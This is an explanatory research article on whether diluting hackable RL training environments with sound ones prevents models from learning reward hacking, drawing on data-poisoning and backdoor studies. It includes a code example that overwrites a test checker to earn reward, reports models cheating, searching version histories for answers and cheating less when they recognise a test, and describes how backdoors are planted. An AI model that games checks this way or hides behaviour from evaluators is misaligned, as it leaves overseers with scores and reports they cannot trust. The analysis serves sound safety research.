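# Does diluting hackable environments prevent learned reward hacking? How to design the experiment

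## What a hackable environment is and why dilution matters

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. AI developers use it after a model has learned to predict text, mainly to teach skills that a computer can check, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. An environment is a task together with the program or judge that scores attempts at it. One model may train on thousands of environments.

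Many training environments are hackable, meaning they have flaws that let a model earn reward without doing the intended task. A bug-fixing task, for example, may have tests so thin that a wrong fix passes them, or the finished fix may be in a file that the model can read. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking, and training treats the hack as a success. Whether a model learns to hack presumably depends on how many hackable environments it meets, but it is less clear whether their number or their proportion matters. Does adding sound environments to dilute the hackable ones keep the model from learning to hack?

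### Proxy reward and true reward

A developer who wants working code can only reward a measurement that tends to go with working code. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the usual proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. The proxy reward is the score the environment gives, and it is the only reward used in training. The true reward is the score an attempt would get from a checker who knew exactly what the task's author intended.

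Take a small Python exercise. The prompt asks for a method `longest_run` that returns the length of the longest run of one repeated letter, so that "abbbcc" gives 3, and it mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will check the answer. The environment defines `run_tests()`, executes the model's code, and then calls `run_tests()`. The reward is 1 if no error comes up and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model submits this:

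```python
class Solution:
    def longest_run(self, s):
        return 3        # wrong for most strings

def run_tests():        # replaces the real checker
    pass
```

The second definition overwrites the checker, so the call does nothing and raises no error. The proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0, and this combination defines a hack. An honest solution would earn 1 on both rewards, and an honest failure would earn 0 on both.

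This is a plausible mistake. *Steering RL Training*, which compares interventions against reward hacking, uses this kind of loophole because builders of coding environments could easily leave it open by having test code run before the model's answer. Moving the definition of `run_tests()` below the model's code would close it. The environment would then be sound in the sense that the known cheats earn no reward, though someone might still find another. For example, if the tests happened to try only strings whose answer is 3, `return 3` would pass without any tampering. An environment is hackable as long as some such attempt exists, whether or not any model has found it yet.

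### How training rewards a hack

A common procedure for this kind of training is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at each task, and GRPO compares every attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation s, the advantage of that attempt is

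Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

The update then raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger this effect. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model.

Suppose the model cannot yet write `longest_run` and makes eight attempts. Seven fail honestly and one overwrites the checker, so the rewards are seven 0s and a single 1. Then m is 0.125 and s is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The hack gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each honest failure gets about −0.38. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Only the hack gets a positive advantage, and the honest failures all get the same negative one, no matter how close they came to working.

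If four of the other seven attempts solve the exercise properly, the group has five 1s and three 0s, so m is 0.625 and s is about 0.484. The hack and the four honest solutions each get +0.77, because the calculation doesn't use the true reward. Together the honest solutions outweigh the hack. They are rarer on hard tasks, which is part of why hard tasks favour hacking. If all eight attempts earn full reward, by whatever means, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group.

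### Forty flaws among 400, or among 4,000

A training mixture is the set of environments a model trains on, together with how often training samples each one. The hackable count, H, is the number of distinct hackable environments in the mixture, and the total count, N, is the number of all distinct environments in it. The hackable share, f, is H/N when training samples every environment equally often. Otherwise, f is the share of training episodes (single attempts at a task) that come from hackable environments.

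Suppose 40 of a developer's 400 environments are hackable, but the developer doesn't know which ones. H is 40 and f is 10%. The developer then buys 3,600 more environments, all of which happen to be sound. N rises to 4,000 and f falls to 1%, but H is still 40. Does the purchase make a model trained on these environments less likely to learn reward hacking?

Either answer is plausible. If each training step samples 64 environments evenly, an average step includes 6.4 hackable ones with the small mixture and only 0.64 with the large one, so honest work makes up a larger share of what each update reinforces. But a full pass through either mixture still covers all 40 flaws, although the larger mixture takes ten times as many steps. We would expect dilution to work if hacking and honest work compete within each update, but not if a model needs to discover a hack only a few times to learn it.

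The two views require very different quality control from a developer. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 hackable environments are enough to teach hacking however large the training set is, in line with the claim from data poisoning research that an attack needs a near-constant number of bad samples. A developer with 4,000 environments must then keep the defect rate below 1%, and one with 40,000 must keep it below 0.1%. The permitted rate keeps falling as the training set grows, and in the limit the developer has to find every flaw. Suppose instead that hacking takes hold only once the hackable fraction f passes 5%. The developer with 40,000 environments could then leave nearly 2,000 flaws in place, and could make up for a bad batch by buying more good environments. Quality control would only have to keep the defect rate below a threshold, which factories know how to do by sampling.

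A developer can't treat 40 flawed tasks as merely wasted, because a model that learns to hack them may also hack in other environments. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models reliably learned to hack, and both also hacked in new environments with a different structure.

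### How common the flaws are

Dilution matters in practice because hackable environments are not rare. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Rajan asked a language model to write deliberately incorrect patches for bug-fixing tasks, ran each project's own tests on them, and counted a task as hackable if at least one wrong patch passed. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, 14 of 49 tasks were hackable (reported as 28.5%). The rate was 25% on R2E-Gym, a larger collection that developers use for training.

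These samples are small. The 25% for R2E-Gym is 4 tasks out of 16, because 4 of the 20 that Rajan drew produced no usable result. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 42% for the SWE-bench figure and from about 10% to 50% for R2E-Gym. The SWE-bench interval understates the uncertainty, since the sample covers only 2 of the benchmark's 12 code repositories and the other ten may have better or worse tests. The R2E-Gym figure is less certain but more relevant to training, because SWE-bench Verified is mainly used to evaluate finished models. Both figures also count a patch as successful when the tests passed, so the claim that the patch was wrong depends largely on the model that wrote it.

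The audit probably undercounts in another respect, because it made few attempts at each task. The first round of attacks on SWE-bench Verified broke 9 tasks. Two more rounds, in which the attacking model could read the logs of its earlier failures, broke another 5. R2E-Gym got only one attempt per task. More attempts would presumably find more flaws, and reinforcement learning makes a great many. This is discouraging for a developer who believes in a fixed number, because a search for every flaw has no natural stopping point. The search was cheap, at about six dollars of model calls for 50 tasks, but repair was harder. When Rajan had a language model write stricter tests for 11 weak tasks, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct solution, and it took repeated tries to bring 9 of the 11 tasks up to standard.

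Rajan also compared the results of 134 models on the same 49 tasks, 14 hackable and 35 robust. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, models passed the hackable ones 14 percentage points more often than the robust ones. That fits the idea that weak tests let bad work through, but the evidence is weaker than it looks with 134 models, because they all took the same tasks. If the 14 hackable tasks are easier in a way the human ratings missed, every model will show the gap. A model can also benefit from a weak test without looking for one, by submitting an honest but incomplete fix.

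Weak tests are only one kind of flaw. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching a project's version history for future code that contained the fix. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the training environments Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through such logs. The paper mentions this figure in passing and gives no sample size, so it deserves some caution, but it concerns a real training set. If the figure is right, f in that mixture was about 67% even without counting weak tests, and the developer's 10% in the example above looks too low.

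Models use such leaks. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an auditor model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a related benchmark. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it found the answer in the version history.

### How often current models hack

The newest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and gives several of the figures below.

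| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The rates in the table vary enormously, but small differences near the top mean little, because the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also defines cheating somewhat more broadly than a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. Its definition includes crossing a boundary on the way to the goal, as when an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

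A model may score low partly because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, with only a couple of days' research behind it, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is a reason not to treat 4.1% as the rate to expect during training.

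Other tests from 2026 give much higher rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on security exercises and found that 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. Explicit instructions and threats cut the models' propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents from six frontier models were told that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any others do it. The 37.1% is a share of passes and the 33% is a share of agents, so the two shouldn't be averaged. In both studies, the models had a real incentive to cheat and the hack rate was well above zero.

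Closing the loophole does not remove the inclination to look for it either. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen coding problems in a hardened environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, first in the version history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui interprets this as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak answers. The behaviour is consistent with that explanation, but a study of already trained models cannot show where the habit came from, so testing the explanation requires training runs in which the experimenter controls the flaws.

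Even a rate from the top of the table would produce some hacks for training to reinforce. Suppose a model hacks in 0.8% of its attempts and makes eight attempts at each of the 40 hackable environments. One pass through the mixture then includes 320 attempts at hackable environments and, on average, between two and three hacks, each with an advantage of up to +2.65. The expected number of hacks per pass is the same whether the mixture also contains 360 or 3,960 sound environments, unless training on the sound ones changes the hack rate.

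## The case that a fixed number is enough

The best evidence for a fixed number comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into a model's training data, often to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and then does what the attacker wanted. Researchers used to assume that the attacker controlled a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, so a larger training set would need proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by fixing the number of poisoned documents and increasing the amount of clean data. The developer's comparison of 40 flaws among 400 tasks with 40 among 4,000 is the same, but for a different kind of training.

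### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so larger models trained on more text. To vary the amount of data separately from model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

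Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller.

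The timing of the backdoors is also consistent with a fixed number being enough. Halfway through training, two models of different sizes have seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. Their backdoors appeared at similar stages of training, most clearly with 500 poisoned documents.

Testing three doses can't show that the required number is exactly constant, because the results would look the same if the smallest model needed 110 documents and the largest needed 240. But if success depended on the documents' share of the training data, a dose that only just worked on the smallest model would have to grow more than twentyfold to work on the largest, and the experiment does rule that out.

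### What changes the number

A second set of experiments varied how the poison was spread. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, from its halfway point, using batches of 1,024 examples. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. The team varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and, separately, how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth).

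At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they came in every batch or in every fifth one, although the second schedule put far more clean data in between. The model needed more poisoned examples when the batches were denser. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. At 10% density, 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over about ten updates, but at 50% they are used up in two. Examples in the same batch all act on the same version of the model, so none can build on what the others taught.

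If that explanation is right, dilution could help a model learn a bad behaviour, because it spreads the same examples over more updates. However, the effect only appeared in batches with a lot of poison. The developer's small mixture, with 6.4 hackable environments in a step of 64, is already at the lowest density in the experiment, so spreading them further may do little more to help the model learn the behaviour.

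Clean data had a clearer effect when it came after the poison. In the Pythia runs, at least 1,700 further steps of clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poison had been spread. With only three such cases, the team declined to say which schedule makes a backdoor last longest. The decay was much greater in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. When all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Spreading the poison evenly through the data avoids this decay, because new poison keeps arriving. A training set that mixes its hackable environments evenly would renew a hack in the same way.

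The other fine-tuning runs repeated the main result with far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. In both cases they varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size.

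The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a larger effect than the hundredfold growth in data. In GPT-3.5 runs with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the required number from 20 to 90. So even in this setting, the number is fixed only for a given training recipe. A count measured in one lab's fine-tuning runs is weak evidence about the count in another lab's reinforcement learning.

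Souly and colleagues also fitted a curve to the GPT-3.5 results. If s is the success rate, n the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones, the curve is

s = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Solving for b gives

b = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/s) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The size of the dataset appears only inside a logarithm of a logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises b by about 17%. (The published constants are rounded, so this ratio is more reliable than the value of b.) If hackable environments followed the same curve, the developer who went from 400 to 4,000 environments would raise the number of flaws needed by only about a tenth. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same data. The curve also shouldn't be trusted far outside the range it came from.

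### Why clean data leaves a trigger alone

The usual explanation is that clean data never contradicts the backdoor. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so none of them shows the model what to do after it. We can write the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, as

loss = (1 − ε) × (loss on clean examples) + ε × (loss on poisoned examples)

where ε is the poisoned share. If the model can tell the two kinds of input apart, it can make both terms small at once by behaving normally without the trigger and badly with it. That solution is the same whether ε is 10% or 0.001%. What remains is whether the model gets enough practice on the poisoned examples to find it, and that depends on their number.

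Without a trigger, the two terms compete. If 1% of otherwise identical prompts are followed by gibberish, the best prediction gives gibberish a probability of 1%, however many examples the model sees, so the prediction depends on the share of poisoned examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poisoning without a trigger and found that the damage to a model's predictions on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Their poisoned and clean models trained on equal amounts of text, so a higher share also meant more poisoned text. The results are therefore consistent with the argument that the share matters, but they don't show whether the share or the amount of poisoned text caused the damage.

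*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tests the trigger's role more directly. The team instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contain no German, but a copy of the same model can sometimes pick up a habit from such data. A copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others. Extra training steps on the 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect. When the team removed the names from all examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

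Here dilution created the backdoor. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show the task without the German habit, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the habit that transfers is

T = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qk))

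Here p is the number of poisoned examples, k is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the resistance to linking the habit with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, T is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. With 100 poisoned examples, T stays near 6% however much clean data there is. The formula thus includes a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in the experiment with 100,000 clean lists.

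The effect has limits that matter for reinforcement learning. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German. Adding more clean data also weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The developer's large mixture has 0.64 hackable environments per step, which would be just past that threshold if it is the same in reinforcement learning.

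Clarke and colleagues also trained on transcripts of reward hacking in which a special instruction asked the model only to pass the grading script. The clean examples were normal answers under a normal instruction. When all 970 training examples were hacks, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under the special instruction. When only 20% were hacks, the figure rose to 15.7%, even though both the number and the share of hacks had fallen by four fifths. Because the training used finished transcripts, this result doesn't show how a model discovers hacks, but it is a reason not to assume that reducing the hacks in training data always reduces their effect.

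Clean data can remove a backdoor when it covers the same behaviour. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor, which had taken 90 or 180 poisoned examples to install. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and later training on clean preferences between more and less harmless answers to such requests deactivated it. Clarke and colleagues mention two earlier cases of the same kind, including one in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data failed to install a general backdoor.

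In the Llama fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues always included as many trigger-free refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the hundredfold growth in the data consisted entirely of harmless instructions. Those runs therefore show only that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor. The GPT-3.5 runs are a stronger test because their clean data consisted of ordinary questions like the poisoned ones, but without the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed there either.

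### Harder behaviours need more poison

Anthropic, which worked on the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A later experiment suggests that the result does have this limit. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to get models that operate a computer to run an attacker's command. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each one through clean training that ended with GRPO.

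With 250 documents, the attack had a success rate of 0% at all three model sizes, even though a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. The number of documents was constant and their share of the text fell steadily as model size increased, so neither explains why the rate rose and then fell. These were single runs, and chance probably played a large part. In the main experiment, with poison at 0.1% of the text, three runs of the 1.7B model gave rates from 0.3% to 9.4%.

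So the number 250 doesn't hold for every behaviour. Each behaviour might still have its own fixed number, but Hu and colleagues didn't test that. They also measured success after long clean training, whereas the 250-document result describes models at the end of pretraining. This difference in timing, rather than the difficulty of the behaviour, may explain some of the gap between the two studies.

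### From poisoned documents to rewarded hacks

The closest test in reinforcement learning supports the claim that a fixed number is enough. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models on mathematics, science and code, and added 200 poisoned prompts for which unsafe answers were rewarded when a trigger was present. The effect was largely the same at different training-set sizes. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 13.9% before training to 66.5% with the 200 prompts alone, and to 67.1% with about 8,000 clean mathematics problems added. This is good evidence that dilution can fail in reinforcement learning too, although a result from Countdown-Code, a testbed for reward hacking, appears to conflict with it.

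Two details limit what this result shows about ordinary hackable environments. Guo and colleagues went through the data five times, so the model made the same number of attempts at poisoned prompts however large the training set was. The result could therefore depend on the number of rewarded attempts rather than the number of distinct prompts. They also selected prompts on which other models already produced the unsafe behaviour some of the time. The attack lost much of its effect without this selection, which ordinary environments lack because their builders don't choose flaws that models are likely to find.

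That selection points to the largest difference between poisoned text and a hackable environment. A poisoned document shows the model the bad behaviour every time the model trains on it, but the model learns nothing about hacking from a hackable environment until it tries a hack. At a hack rate of 0.8%, the developer's 40 hackable environments yield two or three hacks per pass. At a rate of one in 100,000, the same 40 yield only about one hack in 300 passes. The equivalent of a poisoned document is therefore a rewarded hack, and no number of hackable environments can be enough for every model.

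A reward also carries less information than a document. Training on text corrects the model's prediction of every token, while GRPO gives a whole attempt a single score. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, about 50 examples in ordinary fine-tuning had the effect of 200 prompts in reinforcement learning. That ratio is rough, because the two methods used very different learning rates and the fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. The poisoned documents also all taught one response to one trigger, whereas 40 flawed environments may require several different hacks. If a model learns each hack separately, such as overwriting a checker or searching a version history, far fewer than 40 environments teach each one.

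Other features of reinforcement learning could make a small number of hackable environments more dangerous than a small number of poisoned documents. A rewarded hack makes further hacks more likely, so the next pass through the same environments should contain more of them, whereas a poisoned document doesn't affect how many others the model sees. A few early successes might therefore be enough to teach the model to hack, provided that training on sound environments doesn't push the hacking rate back down in between. GRPO strengthens this effect by giving a rare success a large advantage. Developers also tend to reuse environments, which gives the model repeated chances to find the same flaw.

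Whether sound environments push the rate back down depends on whether the flawed ones have anything like a trigger, and often they don't. A bug-fixing task with thin tests can read just like one with thorough tests. If a model submits a careless patch to both, the patch will pass the thin tests and fail the thorough ones. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sound task and four honest ones succeed. Each failed hack then gets an advantage of −1, the kind of direct contradiction that removed backdoors in the experiments above. If the sound task is too hard for the model, all eight attempts fail and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't discourage the hack.

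Some flawed tasks are recognizable, however, and a model that hacks only when it recognizes one has learned something much closer to a backdoor. Clean reinforcement learning does little to remove backdoors. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a pass of GRPO on clean tasks raised a poisoned agent's success rate on normal tasks from 35.4% to 44.6%, but the backdoor still worked 99.7% of the time. The most successful backdoor in the experiments by Hu and colleagues had a success rate of 91.3% before GRPO and 92.7% after it. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the bad behaviour never lowered the model's reward.

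## The case that the fraction decides

A model that can't tell flawed tasks from sound ones can't limit its hacking to the tasks where it works. What it learns about hacking then depends on the average reward for hacking across the whole mixture, which falls when a developer adds sound environments.

### What a hack earns on average

Suppose every attempt is either honest or a hack. A hack earns 1 in a hackable environment and 0 in a sound one, so over the mixture it earns

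f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0 = f

An honest attempt earns 1 when it succeeds. If it succeeds at the same rate s in both kinds of environment, it earns s on average. When a share h of all attempts are hacks, the average reward is

R = h × f + (1 − h) × s

A small increase in h changes R by (f − s) times that increase. Training that raises the average reward therefore makes hacking more common when f is greater than s, and less common when f is smaller. H and N matter only through their ratio.

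When f = 5% and honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, they earn twice as much as hacks, so training discourages hacking. If they succeed only 2% of the time, a hack earns two and a half times as much as an honest attempt, and training encourages hacking. For the developer with 40 flawed environments, buying 3,600 sound ones cuts the average reward for a hack from 0.10 to 0.01. If the model's honest success rate is 5%, hacks earn more than honest attempts before the purchase and less after it, although H is still 40.

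GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves the threshold at f = s. It then divides by the standard deviation, which gives some groups more weight than others, so it doesn't follow the average reward exactly. Take a group of eight attempts with one hack, and let k be the number of successes among the seven honest attempts. The hack's advantage is +√((7 − k)/(k + 1)) in a hackable environment and −√(k/(8 − k)) in a sound one. If all tasks are equally hard, the hack's average loss in sound environments is exactly s/(1 − s) times its average gain in hackable ones, so gains and losses still balance at f = s.

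The rule f = s is a good approximation, but it isn't exact. The threshold changes once hacks are common enough for several to appear in the same group. With s = 10%, it rises to about 13% when half of all attempts are hacks. The threshold also changes when tasks vary in difficulty. If the model has no chance on half of the tasks and solves the others 20% of the time, s still averages 10%, but the threshold for a hack that is alone in its group is about 9%.

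The success rate matters as much as the share in this argument, and it is lowest on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games. For most models and games, the hack rate rose steadily as the game got harder. Making a task impossible had a similar effect on an Opus model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments, raising its hack rate from 37% to 97%. Both results come from models that were already trained and may just hack as a last resort, so they are consistent with the argument but don't test its threshold.

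The relevant f is also narrower than the share of environments with any flaw, because each hack works only in environments with a matching flaw. If 5% of environments are hackable, but through five different flaws that each appear in 1% of the mixture, each hack earns only 0.01 on average. In a later version of the SWE-bench Verified audit, Rajan put the hackable share at 22.4%, or 57.8% with a stronger attacker. But a wrong patch that passes one weak set of tests needn't resemble one that passes another, so no single kind of careless patch would pass that often.

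A more serious problem is the assumption that every attempt is either honest or a hack. In the `longest_run` exercise, a model could write its best honest solution and also overwrite `run_tests()`. The overwrite would do nothing in a sound environment, but it would make a failed solution pass in a hackable one. The combined attempt earns s + f(1 − s), which is more than s for any f above zero. With s = 10%, diluting the mixture from f = 10% to 1% shrinks the gain from 9 percentage points to 0.9. Dilution can therefore slow the learning of such a hack, but it can't reverse it unless the hack lowers reward in sound environments.

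### Making hacks unprofitable

A commenter on the LessWrong post *anthropic has some alignment problems* has proposed adding such a cost. The post discusses Anthropic's account of its own quality control. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The post treats the whole 10% as hackable, which probably overstates f. It argues that getting down to 1% would help, but that no developer will get to zero.

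The commenter replied that zero isn't necessary. A developer only needs cheating to lower the model's expected reward in any given environment. That requires catching and punishing most attempts, and having no recognizable group of tasks that reliably rewards cheating. On this view, the problem with a mixture in which 10% of environments are hackable is that failed hacks in the other 90% go unpunished, or that the model learns which 10% to hack.

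We can add this to the payoff argument. Suppose the developer detects every hack in the sound environments and deducts a penalty c. A pure hack then earns f − (1 − f)c on average, and training favours it over honest work only if

f > (s + c) / (1 + c)

When s = 2%, a penalty of only 0.1 raises the threshold from 2% to about 11%. It also creates a threshold of about 9% for the combined attempt, which had none before. A small penalty for failed hacks may therefore do more than buying many sound environments, provided the developer can tell a failed hack from an honest failure.

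The same discussion includes the caveat that a model that never hacks in training may have learned either not to cheat or to cheat only when it stands to gain. Deterrence could produce either result, and real work after training offers plenty of opportunities to gain by cheating.

### Thresholds in the theory of noisy verifiers

Research on noisy verifiers, which are checkers that sometimes score attempts wrongly, also finds a threshold. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO as a competition between right and wrong answers. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The deciding quantity is J = TPR − FPR. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case p changes at the rate

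dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so wrong answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below zero. As long as J is above zero, errors in the checker only slow the decline of wrong answers.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with randomly flipped rewards, with five runs per setting. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training and 20.8% after training with an accurate checker. With J = 0 it reached 13.4%, and with J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. When the checker accepted all right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the model still improved slightly, to 14.6%.

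This apparently large tolerance for bad rewards doesn't carry over to hackable environments. The errors were random, independent for each attempt and spread evenly over all tasks, so the model had no way to earn false rewards on purpose. A hackable environment accepts the same hack every time. If it also accepts every correct answer, J for hacks against correct answers is zero in that environment, however high the average J of the mixture is. The theory also compares wrong answers with right ones, whereas the payoff argument compares hacks with honest attempts that may fail. Because a model can't choose to succeed when it makes an honest attempt, hacking can earn more reward than honest attempts at a much lower error rate than the theory suggests.

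*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Lv and colleagues that concentrated the errors in particular tasks by rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones on a chosen share of the training questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. At 50% it learned nothing. The payoff argument gives the same threshold, because when a fraction f of the questions is reversed, a wrong answer earns an average reward of f and a right one earns 1 − f. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, so the threshold isn't the same for every model. Reversing more questions raises both their number and their share, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

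The survey's main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, for example, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker with deliberate faults. When the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, Qwen3-1.7B-Base still solved 82.2% of the problems by the end of training, against 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model solved only 0.6%, because it had learned to write Python-like code with an invented result instead of doing the sum.

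In a further experiment, the word "python" earned the false reward only some of the time. For a model that can't tell tasks apart, this is much like a hack that works in only some environments. When the word earned the reward 100% of the time, training collapsed. At 80%, the Qwen run began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word.

The last result contradicts the simplest form of the payoff argument. Honest attempts at these sums succeeded only about 20% of the time at the start, so a hack rewarded 50% of the time should have spread. But with an accurate checker, honest success rises to about 90% during training, so it probably passed 50% before the hack could spread. If so, a hack spreads only if f stays above s for long enough, and a hack that the model rarely tries needs longer than a common one. A developer may then be able to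 prevent the hack even with f above the model's starting success rate, as long as the model learns the honest task quickly.

Egashira and colleagues also tried something close to dilution, using an accurate checker for some of the training steps. Using it at one step in ten only slightly delayed the collapse caused by "python", but using it at every other step prevented the collapse. But in most of these mixed runs, the model learned to do the sum correctly while still producing whatever triggered the false reward, which is the combined attempt again. The accurate steps protected the model's arithmetic but did not discourage the trigger.

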